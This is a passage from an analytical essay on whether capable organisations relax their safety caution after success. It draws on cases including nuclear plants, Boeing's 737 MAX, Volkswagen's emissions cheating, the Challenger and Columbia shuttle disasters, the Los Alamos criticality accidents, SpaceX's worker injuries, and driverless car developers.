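The right-hand column adjusts for reactors having more opportunities for trouble when they run for more of the year. Workers' total radiation exposure also fell, by about 25%. The figures in the middle column are imprecise, but safety probably did not get much worse. Shutdowns and enforcement actions are unlikely to have risen by more than about 6%.

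Hausman's explanation is that outages became more expensive for the owners. A nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so it loses money whenever it stops. The thesis gives running costs of 2.17 cents per kilowatt-hour for nuclear plants and 4.05 cents for fossil-fuel steam plants. If the fossil-fuel plants set the market price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor that stops for a day loses about $450,000 in operating profit. A regulated utility could often pass part of that loss on to customers.

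The new owners responded by managing the plants better. They refuelled faster, and one company used its jet to fly a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another to repair a generator. The same improvements made the plants more productive and reduced the number of dangerous events.

Some of the rise in output may have been recovery from long outages at a few of the transferred plants in the late 1990s. Recovery is a less likely explanation for the safety results, because the transferred plants' safety records before the transfer were similar to those of the other plants.

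Nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. Areas such as spent fuel storage and site security may also have little effect on daily output, so owners have less financial reason to look after them. Hausman (2014), in a London School of Economics blog post, adds that the result depends on a strong regulator with the power to shut down unsafe plants, and might not hold at a plant close to retirement.

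Nuclear plants also don't compete for a single prize. Each sells the electricity it makes, and an owner gains little by finishing a repair before a rival does. The owners had an incentive to prevent failures that stopped production, and another to prevent the many other failures over which the regulator could halt production. A company racing to launch a new product may have neither incentive.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

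Yudkowsky and Soares cite Boeing and Volkswagen as companies that cut corners and stayed competitive. But a company that cuts corners may also be losing its engineering skill.

In 2011, Airbus was winning large orders for the A320neo, an existing airliner with more efficient engines. Boeing put aside the idea of a new aircraft and fitted new engines to the 737, a design from the 1960s. The engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically.

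MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings made it push the nose down repeatedly, and two aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Boeing had some warning about MCAS. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly in a simulator, and considered the outcome catastrophic. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the aircraft was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives described both events. It also found that Boeing had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a strong reason to present the new aircraft as almost identical to the old one.

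Boeing also knew how to build a safer version, since its military tanker had a similar system that used two sensors. So the main problem with the MAX seems to be that Boeing had the necessary skill and didn't use it. The case also fits the race model fairly well, because Boeing and Airbus were closely matched and neither had much of a lead to give up for safety.

There is evidence of a wider decline, however. Boeing's 787 reached its first customer in 2011, more than three years late, and regulators grounded it in 2013 after batteries overheated. In 2019, Boeing's Starliner spacecraft failed to reach the International Space Station on its first test flight because its clock was wrong. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight after factory workers left out four bolts. Late deliveries and wrong clocks are failures of engineering and management even when no one gets hurt, and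 the same weaknesses could have made the aircraft less safe.

Boeing was probably careless about safety on the 737 MAX while it was still highly competent at engineering, and it later did badly at both. Airlines had ordered about 5,000 of the aircraft by the time regulators grounded it, so even if Boeing had lost some skill, it could still build a complicated machine that customers wanted.

### Volkswagen's diesel engines

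From 2006, Volkswagen engineers worked on a new diesel engine for cars to be sold in the United States, which had strict limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases. According to the facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, supervisors realised that they couldn't design an engine that would both meet the limits and attract enough customers. Engineers then wrote software that recognised an official test from signs such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the emission controls up for the test and down on the road.

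This was not an accident that nobody foresaw. The people responsible knew that the cars broke the law, so more foresight wouldn't have helped.

Whether Volkswagen's engineers were competent depends on the task. Their software fooled regulators for years, and the cars were economical and pleasant to drive. But the engineers failed to build a clean diesel at the price and performance Volkswagen wanted, and the cheating hid that failure.

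In road tests that West Virginia University researchers published in 2014, two diesel Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, while a diesel BMW mostly stayed within the limit. This suggests that Volkswagen could have made clean engines if it had accepted higher costs or fewer sales. The BMW was bigger and more expensive, though, so the comparison doesn't prove that Volkswagen could have met the limit in a cheap car.

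The scandal cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, but the company remained one of the world's two largest carmakers. Before the scandal broke, anyone who rated carmakers by their sales and official test results would have rated Volkswagen's engineering highly, partly because of the cheating.

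## How past success weakens caution in capable organisations

Volkswagen's engineers knew their cars broke the law. But an organisation can also become less careful without anyone deciding to cheat, because each success makes its precautions look stricter than necessary.

Caution usually starts to weaken when a team finds a flaw in a product that works anyway. The team takes this as a sign that the flaw is tolerable and leaves it in place, and may also relax a limit or drop a test. When the product works again, the relaxed limit becomes the normal one, and the team judges the next problem against it.

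Success is some evidence of safety, so each step can seem reasonable. The trouble lies in what the team counts as a success. Suppose engineers find a flaw in a rocket and think it equally likely to be minor or serious, with these made-up odds:

| Result of a flight | If the flaw is minor | If the flaw is serious |
|---|---|---|
| No damage | 94% | 40% |
| Damage, but the rocket survives | 5% | 40% |
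| Rocket lost | 1% | 20% |

The next rocket survives with damage. An engineer who takes the damage into account should be worried, because the chance that the flaw is minor has fallen from 50% to 5 ÷ (5 + 40) = 11%. A manager who notes only that the rocket survived will calculate that chance as 99 ÷ (99 + 80) = 55% and feel slightly safer.

Skilled teams have more opportunity to let success weaken their caution. A team whose product fails one time in five has four successes, on average, before its first failure, while a team whose product fails one time in 100 has 99. If the second team relaxes a little after each success, its record may look best when the danger is greatest. For example, if the risk of an accident starts at 1 in 1,000 per flight and doubles after every five successes, the team has about an even chance of completing 35 flights without an accident. The risk on the next flight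 is then about 1 in 8.

### Challenger's O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings, and its engineers had expected that hot gas would never touch them.

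The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the problem to a 1977 test, in which the joint opened slightly under pressure instead of closing more tightly. Thiokol's engineers didn't expect this to cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", but NASA didn't change it.

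The shuttle began flying in 1981, and the damage that NASA and Thiokol were willing to accept grew over the next four years:

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into an O-ring on the second flight | Didn't mention it at the review before the next flight |
| 1982 | The second ring might not work as a backup | Classed the joint as able to destroy the shuttle by a single failure, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
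| February 1984 | Damage to two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches and that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing |
| January 1985 | Soot had passed the first ring on the coldest launch yet, at 53°F (12°C) | Called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | One ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup was damaged | Placed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |

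The April damage was almost twice the supposed maximum. Managers blamed a leak test that had been too gentle to reveal a bad seal, and raised its pressure. But both organisations knew that a stronger test could blow holes in the putty protecting the rings. Before the first increase in test pressure, 12% of flights had trouble in the nozzle joints. The figure rose to 56% after that increase and to 88% after the next.

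Officials were also reassured by an experiment in which a ring failed only when it was cut to a depth of its full radius. Gas had eroded only a third of the radius on an earlier flight, so they claimed a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this claim in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He argued that if a crack goes a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the design has failed and has no safety factor.

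On the evening before *Challenger*'s launch, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. The forecast was much colder, and the joints were at about 31°F (−1°C) the next morning. NASA officials objected that the engineers' data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Thiokol's managers talked privately and withdrew the company's advice, although its engineers still opposed the launch. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original advice or the engineers' continuing opposition.

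The data looked weak partly because the managers compared only the flights with damage, which had taken place at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F. The pattern is clear when the undamaged flights are included. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage in the type of joint that later failed, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four of the coldest flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 1 in 250.

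The accident may have reflected gaps in competence as well as carelessness. NASA and Thiokol both had engineers who could see the danger, and Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill people. But the Commission found that neither organisation fully understood how the joint sealed, and nobody did the simple comparison of temperatures. Thiokol may also have been a weak choice for this part of the work. When four companies bid for the boosters in 1973, NASA's assessors ranked it last for design, development and verification, and it won mainly on cost.

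NASA was competent enough to build and fly the shuttle, but its knowledge of this joint was poor. A more cautious organisation would have stopped flying until it understood the damage.

### Accepting damage and trimming margins

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent about ten years studying the decision to launch *Challenger*. She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process in which people repeatedly accept results that deviate from what the design predicted, until those results seem normal.

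Vaughan, in *System Effects*, explains why the warnings were less obvious at the time than they look now. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one without any, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. The cold launch in January 1985 was a weak warning, since such weather seemed unlikely to return. Other damage became so common that engineers took it as a sign that the joint was working as expected. NASA also had a schedule to keep, and its senior reviewers relied on analysis from the project teams they were supposed to check.

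According to a summary on the website Psych Safety, Vaughan concluded that nobody broke the rules or knowingly risked lives. That is probably a little too generous, because NASA's procedures required Marshall to report the 1985 launch constraint to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that it had failed to do so.

In *Challenger* (1988), William Starbuck and Frances Milliken describe a more deliberate process, which they call "fine-tuning". They argue that engineers and managers pursue partly inconsistent goals while both try to learn from experience. Repeated success makes them more confident that they will succeed again, and their adjustments gradually make failure more likely until something serious goes wrong.

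In this account, people deliberately change the system or its rules, perhaps to save time or money, whereas in Vaughan's the joint can stay much the same while people's idea of acceptable damage changes. Both happened with the shuttle's main engines, which Feynman also examined. Originally, engineers could approve an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had run twice as long without failing. After cracks appeared in some turbine blades at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit for those blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the margin. NASA then counted a blade as failed only if it broke, so it treated a cracked blade as a maintenance problem.

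The two accounts suggest different ways to prevent accidents. To counter fine-tuning, it may be enough to give one group the job of defending safety margins and the power to refuse. But if Vaughan is right, that group may also come to see the damage as normal, so the organisation will need outsiders to look at it afresh.

### Columbia's foam

After the *Challenger* accident, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed and never lost another shuttle to that fault. The agency also promised to put safety ahead of the schedule. The next 87 shuttle flights all returned safely.

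On 1 February 2003, *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing, which let in hot gas during re-entry.

The shuttle's designers had not allowed for debris like this, but foam had been hitting shuttles since the first flight. It usually did minor damage, so NASA came to treat it as a maintenance issue. In October 2002, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit a booster, and NASA flew the next mission without fixing the problem. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers didn't obtain them. A few days after the accident, shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

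Those 87 safe flights were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Feynman had put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1% per flight, while NASA's managers claimed 1 in 100,000. At a 1% risk, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row is 42%, so the record was consistent with Feynman's estimate. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 68.

Successful flights also helped to undo the reforms NASA made after *Challenger*. Vaughan describes how the agency set up a new safety office but didn't give it direct authority over the safety staff at each centre, who were still funded by the activities they were checking. When budgets fell in the 1990s, NASA cut safety staff again, and the run of safe flights made the cuts look justified.

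NASA's competence in 2003 was mixed, as it had been in 1986. Its staff found the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch. But Boeing, which analysed the likely damage, had lost experienced people when it relocated the work, and its analysis suffered. A lack of caution seems to have been the bigger problem. Investigators later fired a piece of foam at a wing panel and made a large hole. NASA could have run that test at almost any time in the previous 20 years, but it had not taken the foam seriously enough to do so.

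### Experiments on near misses

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested whether people treat a lucky escape as a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of an imaginary uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version, such as skipping checks to save time, but the spacecraft succeeded in one, failed in another, and survived a fault by luck in the third.

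The participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had gone well. They rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission had failed, though all three had made identical decisions. Both NASA staff and students did this, so familiarity with space missions was not much protection.

In other experiments, participants had to decide, for instance, whether to drive a Mars rover when a dust storm might damage it. Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same figures on failures but told only one about earlier near misses. That group felt less in danger and was more likely to choose the risky option, even though the calculated risk was the same for both groups.

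Becoming less cautious after repeated success isn't always irrational. Someone who has often driven unharmed through storms that were called dangerous has some reason to doubt the official estimate of the risk. But an escape that depended on luck is a poor reason for more confidence, especially if there was damage.

The way people describe a near miss also affects how cautious they are afterwards. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied choices about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that didn't happen, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. An organisation might therefore counter some of the effect by describing its near misses more honestly.

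The experiments show that a lucky outcome by itself can change people's judgement, because chance decided which version each participant saw. They don't show whether skilled people are more prone to the mistake than others. The participants made quick decisions about imaginary dangers, so the effect may be smaller in a team that discusses a real fault for months. It could also be larger, because people in a real team have careers to protect and deadlines to meet.

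### The plutonium core at Los Alamos

The scientists who built the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, New Mexico, were among the most capable in the world, but some of them worked with plutonium in a way that was safe only if nobody's hand slipped.

To learn how much plutonium a bomb needed, experimenters surrounded a plutonium core with material that reflected neutrons back into it. Enough of this material would start a chain reaction and release a burst of radiation. They built these assemblies by hand, adding one piece at a time while watching a neutron counter.

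The physicist Robert Wilson once saw a colleague stacking cubes of nuclear material with the counter off. It lit up as soon as they turned it back on, and Wilson recalled that a few more cubes could have been lethal. He complained angrily to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, but had to leave the next day and did not pursue the matter. APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2014) quotes him as saying, "To this day, the incident is on my conscience."

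On 21 August 1945, Harry Daghlian was working alone at night, stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium core. The neutron counter showed that adding the last brick would set off a chain reaction. As he pulled the brick away, it slipped onto the assembly, exposing him to radiation that killed him 25 days later.

Nine months after that accident, Louis Slotin was showing the same core to colleagues. He was lowering a beryllium shell over it, with only the tip of a screwdriver holding one edge up. The screwdriver slipped and the shell closed. Slotin died nine days later, and seven other people in the room received significant doses of radiation.

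*Criticality and Radiation Accidents* notes that both men had been on the team that assembled the core for the first atomic bomb test. They were very likely skilled and aware of the danger. Wartime urgency may explain why the laboratory began doing these experiments by hand, but the practice continued after Daghlian's death, and the war had been over for months when Slotin died. Perhaps Daghlian's colleagues saw his death as the result of one man's slip, when the real fault was a method that made any slip potentially fatal.

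After the second death, Los Alamos ended the manual experiments and ran later ones by remote control. The laboratory still had at least five more unintended chain reactions in experiments with uranium metal by 1960. One severely damaged the equipment, but none killed anyone, probably because the scientists were further away, not because they were more skilful than Daghlian and Slotin. Similar experiments killed two people at the Soviet laboratory Chelyabinsk-70 in 1968 and one at Sarov, in Russia, in 1997.

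### Boeing's Starliner

A more recent example is the first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule. Starliner had serious thruster problems on both earlier uncrewed tests, but Boeing and NASA said it was ready to carry people, according to the space news site Payload. In June 2024, five of its 28 thrusters malfunctioned as it approached the International Space Station with two astronauts on board. Four recovered in time for the capsule to dock safely.

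NASA's investigation report, published in February 2026, describes a "posture of risk acceptance" among leaders at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew programme, in a passage quoted by the blogger Michael Roberto. The Space Review reports that tests before the first flight, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might overheat beyond their approved limits. The capsule also lacked some of the backups NASA required for leaving orbit. SpaceQ reports that this flaw dated from early in development, but nobody identified it until preparations for the crewed flight.

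Past success only partly explains the lack of caution over Starliner. The capsule had flown just twice before, and several of the faults were plain engineering failures. According to Aerospace America, NASA had supervised Boeing so loosely that the agency lacked the knowledge to certify the capsule with confidence. Production pressure was also strong, and witnesses said managers believed they could succeed only if Starliner launched. But NASA and Boeing did put people on board after two flights on which the thrusters had malfunctioned and the capsule had still returned to Earth.

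NASA was more careful once the crew had reached the station. It couldn't explain the thruster failures, so it brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts returned months later with SpaceX. Although Starliner landed safely, NASA classed the flight as a "Type A" mishap, the category that includes *Challenger* and *Columbia* (Bloomberg, *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters*, 2026). Organisations should treat near misses this seriously rather than take a safe outcome as proof that the concerns were wrong, though NASA took 20 months to do so.

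### Programmes that didn't end in disaster

Almost all these cases are famous because they went badly. Perhaps most successful organisations relax their precautions and nothing goes wrong, or perhaps they were too cautious at first and were right to relax them. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were.

The main engines had worked perfectly on *Challenger*'s last flight, so Feynman asked whether he would have found the same weaknesses if an engine had failed instead of a booster. He did find them in the engines, as the turbine blades show, but not in the flight software. A separate group tested each new program as a suspicious customer would, and the programmers treated any error the group found as serious. Even there, managers had begun to suggest that such expensive tests were unnecessary so late in the shuttle's history.

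So NASA had relaxed its standards in some areas, including the main engines, and kept them in another. No shuttle was ever lost to a main engine failure, so lower standards don't always end in disaster. NASA also halted flights for faults that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, which Vaughan gives as another reason not to call it reckless in general.

As with the Washington subway, researchers would need the same records from similar programmes that had no accident, and scorers who didn't know the outcomes. The scorers would look at why a team relaxed each limit. A team is learning if it relaxes a limit because tests have explained the damage. If its only reason is that the last few flights survived, it may just have been lucky.

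The study would also have to be large. Researchers would need about 2,300 flights in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in risk from 1% to 2% per flight, at the usual 5% significance threshold. They could instead count damage that stopped short of disaster. If that happened on 20% of flights in one group and 40% in the other, about 80 flights in each would be enough. But this works only if teams keep recording the damage after they have stopped worrying about it. NASA's Marshall centre never entered the O-ring erosion from the shuttle's second flight in its problem-tracking system.

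## Who sees the failures and who pays for them

When NASA's Marshall centre left the O-ring erosion out of its problem-tracking system, later engineers lost a chance to learn from it. A team learns about safety from its own failures only if they happen often enough to study, somebody notices them, and the team itself suffers from them. When all three conditions hold, a team that wants its product to succeed has to make it safer. Otherwise, the team can become very good at its job without learning much about safety.

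A fault's frequency matters because testing is unlikely to reveal a rare one. A fault that appears once in 100 uses will turn up about 30 times in 3,000 tests, but one that appears once in a million uses has only a 0.3% chance of turning up at all.

The team also needs a reason to act. Suppose a $1 million repair would remove a 5% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million, so the repair is worth making. But if the company would have to pay only $10 million of the damage, its expected loss is $0.5 million, and it saves money by skipping the repair.

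This may explain why the evidence from different industries conflicts. The nuclear owners Hausman studied paid for every stoppage, whereas Volkswagen lost nothing when people breathed its cars' exhaust until researchers measured the emissions on the road. If so, even a single company should be better at preventing the failures it pays for than those it doesn't.

### What rocket makers learn from failed launches

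A failed launch is public, usually destroys an expensive cargo, and often grounds the rocket for months. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the launch industry to study how organisations learn. Organisations generally improve with experience, but it was unclear whether they learn more from successes or failures, so Madsen and Desai compared the effects of each on later performance.

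They found that launch organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that those lessons faded more slowly. The size of a failure and the organisation's earlier experience affected how much it learned. This fits the space shuttle programme, in which NASA redesigned the booster joint after *Challenger* but learned little from the flights on which foam did minor damage.

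University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes space launch as a field where failures are "high profile and hard to conceal", so the result may not apply to industries where failures are easy to hide. The university also says that organisations that fail spectacularly often flourish more in the long run. This claim needs some caution, because an organisation that fails and closes has no later launches to count.

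The study also measured whether rockets worked. An organisation might learn much more from losing a satellite than from a technician breaking a hand.

### SpaceX's rockets and its workers

SpaceX's first three launches, all of its small Falcon 1 rocket, failed between 2006 and 2008. The company had almost run out of money when the fourth succeeded, so it had a strong reason to learn from the failures. Its next rocket, Falcon 9, became one of the most reliable ever built.

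OutRocket's *Falcon 9*, a launch tracker, lists 706 launches by 25 November 2026, with a 99% success rate. Of those, 165 were in 2025. A slightly older count on doc.surf, which includes the larger Falcon Heavy, lists 628 full successes in 631 launches. Two rockets failed in flight and one left a secondary cargo in the wrong orbit. The count excludes a rocket that exploded on the ground before a test. The current version of Falcon 9 had failed once in 564 flights, compared with two failures in 135 flights for the space shuttle.

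After each failure, SpaceX stopped flying, looked for the cause and changed something. When a Falcon 9 broke up in 2015, for instance, the company traced the accident to a metal strut that snapped far below its rated load, and began testing each strut. It also learns a lot about smaller faults from its more than 100 launches a year, especially because it recovers and inspects most of its boosters.

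SpaceX's record on worker safety is much worse. A Reuters investigation, republished by Carrier Management (2023), documented at least 600 injuries since 2014, including eight accidents that led to amputations, and one death. Reuters also calculated injury rates for four sites from data SpaceX filed with the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The official average for makers of missiles and space vehicles was 0.8 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers in 2022.

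jatan.space's *A worrisome report on safety issues at SpaceX* points out that related official categories, which include makers of engines and other parts, had averages of 1.2 and 1.4, and considers these fairer comparisons. This table uses both the lowest and the highest average.

| SpaceX site | Injuries per 100 workers, 2022 | Compared with 0.8 | Compared with 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brownsville, Texas (Starship) | 4.8 | 6.0 times | 3.4 times |
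| McGregor, Texas (rocket tests) | 2.7 | 3.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hawthorne, California (manufacturing) | 1.8 | 2.3 times | 1.3 times |
| Redmond, Washington (satellites) | 0.8 | 1.0 times | 0.6 times |

The Brownsville rate rose to 5.9 in 2023, according to Carrier Management (2024). The Texas Observer calculated that the 2025 rate at the site, now called Starbase, was still more than five times the national average for comparable factories, and OSHA confirmed the calculation (*Worker's Death at SpaceX Factory Followed Hundreds of Injuries in Recent Years*). These figures exclude contractors such as Jose Luis Bautista, a 25-year-old who fell about 50 feet to his death at Starbase in May 2026 when a steel beam came loose.

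SpaceX pays very little in fines for these accidents. Federal and Californian regulators fined it a total of $50,836 for one death and seven serious incidents, or about $6,400 each, while a single Falcon 9 launch sells for roughly $70 million. More recent penalties are also small for such a company. The trade magazine ISHN reports that SpaceX is contesting $115,850 in penalties over a crane collapse. *SpaceX fights $6,000 WA fine for toxic exposure* (Ford, 2026) reports that the company is also contesting a $6,000 fine in Washington state, where workers had filed dozens of internal complaints about symptoms they blamed on chemicals from a neighbouring laboratory.

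An injury can expose a company to fines, lawsuits, compensation claims and the loss of trained staff. But injuries are easier to overlook than rocket explosions. SpaceX's sites failed to file their annual injury data for most of the years after 2016, when the law began to require it, and Reuters found no penalty for this.

SpaceX did not answer questions from Reuters or the Texas Observer. Its account comes mainly from its written reply to California's regulator about a 2022 accident, in which part of an engine flew off during a pressure test and fractured a technician's skull. The company said it trained its staff extensively, had analysed and tested the part, and could not reasonably have foreseen the failure, nor could anyone else. It held the engineer in charge of the part responsible. Two former employees told Reuters that tests had already revealed a flaw in the part and that the redesigned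 version wasn't ready in time.

Former executives said SpaceX's leaders blamed the high injury rates on a young workforce in a dangerous industry, and thought the company did more manufacturing and flew more missions than its competitors. This may be partly right, because Starbase has been a building site as well as a factory. But the average injury rate in American construction was about 2.4 in 2022, half the rate at Brownsville.

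More than a dozen current and former workers told Reuters that cutting corners helped keep SpaceX ahead of its competitors. Another former engineer thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and safety. Neither opinion shows what would have happened if SpaceX had spent more on protecting its workers.

The contrast between reliable rockets and injured workers is also weaker when SpaceX's sites are compared. Starbase, the worst site for injuries, builds Starship, a much larger rocket that is still in testing and often explodes. SpaceX builds Falcon 9, its more mature rocket, at Hawthorne, where the injury rate in 2025 was less than half of Starbase's. But even Hawthorne's injury rate was above the industry average in 2022, although Falcon 9 was far more reliable than most rockets.

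A Starship explosion affects outsiders as well as SpaceX. Vogell, Philip and Waldron (2026), in *We're Too Close to the Debris*, report that the rocket exploded twice in three months over busy airspace. One pilot, low on fuel, declared an emergency and flew 283 passengers through an area where debris might fall. The Federal Aviation Administration did not try to suspend SpaceX's licence, but it requires an investigation after such accidents. After a flight in May 2026, it told SpaceX to complete one before launching again, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026).

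SpaceX wants Starship to stop exploding, so its engineering should eventually make those passengers safer. Until then, they share the danger of its test flights. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX claims a mission success rate above 99% in its prospectus, but a definition in its *S-1/A*, a version of that prospectus, excludes Starship test flights from that rate.

### Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Three American developers of driverless cars had very different safety records, even though this technology should be a favourable case for the optimists. Avoiding collisions is part of the product's function, and crashes are visible and fairly frequent.

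One rough measure of the companies' technical progress is how far their test cars travelled before a human driver had to take over. Cruise and Waymo reported their 2017 and 2022 figures to California. The New York Times reported Uber's figure, which was for Arizona.

| Developer | Miles between interventions, 2017 or early 2018 | Miles between interventions, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Struggling to reach 13 | No longer testing |
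| Cruise | About 1,250 | About 96,000 |
| Waymo | About 5,600 | About 17,000 |

The companies tested on different roads and partly decided for themselves what to count, so only very large differences mean much. Uber was almost certainly far behind in 2018, but Cruise's lead over Waymo in 2022 is much less certain.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she would cross the car's path. The software's designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

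The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response by a second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms made the car brake unnecessarily. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The company relied on the human operator to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and said Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed. Uber's driverless car division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. Several months earlier, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras could show whether operators were watching the road, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

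Visible failures are of little use if nobody has the job of acting on them. Uber had plenty of warnings before Herzberg's death. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes in the previous 18 months, although in most of them another vehicle had hit the Uber. The Information later reported that five days before she died, a manager named Robbie Miller had emailed executives to complain about the cars' frequent collisions and the poor behaviour of some operators.

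After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and made other changes. It told the NTSB that in a simulation of the same scene, the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. So the company was able to fix the fatal weakness within about 18 months, once it had a strong enough reason.

Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, had driverless taxis in San Francisco by 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

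Cruise's engineers had designed the car to pull over after some collisions so that it wouldn't block traffic. Like the alarm rule in Leveson's chemical reactor, this was sensible in most cases, but it was terrible in this crash because a person was trapped under the car. This happens so rarely that even millions of miles of driving may never produce an example.

The next day, Cruise met regulators and tried to show them a video of the crash. Its staff didn't tell them that the car had dragged the woman, and internet problems may have kept some officials from seeing that part. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings. The firm found no evidence that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive regulators. It blamed failings that included poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude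 towards officials.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise later admitted to filing a false report in a federal investigation. It paid a $500,000 criminal fine and a $1.5 million civil penalty. Losing permission to operate did far more damage than the fines. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

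Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and about 80% fewer crashes causing any injury. Waymo researchers found similar reductions in a peer-reviewed paper on the first 56.7 million of those miles.

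Critics point out that Waymo's own staff did much of the analysis. They had to estimate how often human drivers crash on similar roads, and many minor crashes go unreported. These problems could affect the exact percentages but are unlikely to account for differences this large. Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, raises the more basic objection that Waymo's cars haven't driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people. American drivers average about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect fewer than two deaths if they drove as far as Waymo's cars have.

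Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In late 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, repeatedly recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses that had stopped for children. Waymo updated its software and later issued a recall, but the school district reported more violations after the first update. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. Waymo now has good reason to fix the problem, but it might have taken longer to notice without the cameras.

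Technical rank and safety record broadly agreed for Uber, which was behind on both, and Waymo, which was strong on both, but not for Cruise. Cruise had one of the most advanced driverless cars in the world, and by one official measure it was ahead of Waymo the year before its crash. With only three developers, the two rankings would match exactly by chance one time in six, so even perfect agreement would have been weak evidence. Some agreement is also built into the comparison, because a car that hits people is a badly engineered car.

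### How the US Navy certifies its submarines

If a failure is too rare to learn from, an institution can check for its causes instead. The US Navy has done this since it lost the USS *Thresher*, one of the most advanced submarines of its time. *Thresher* sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, after a long stay in a shipyard, killing all 129 people on board.

The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The reactor then shut down, and ice probably blocked the compressed air that the crew needed to surface the submarine. During the shipyard stay, inspectors had used ultrasound to test 145 of the roughly 3,000 similar joints, and 14% of those tested were below standard. If the rest were no better, about 400 of the untested joints were also below standard when the submarine went to sea.

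The Navy set up its SUBSAFE programme within a year. SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of a submarine and make sure the crew can recover if some gets in. It covers the hull, the pipes and valves exposed to the sea, and the equipment for surfacing. It doesn't cover weapons or the nuclear reactor, which have their own programmes.

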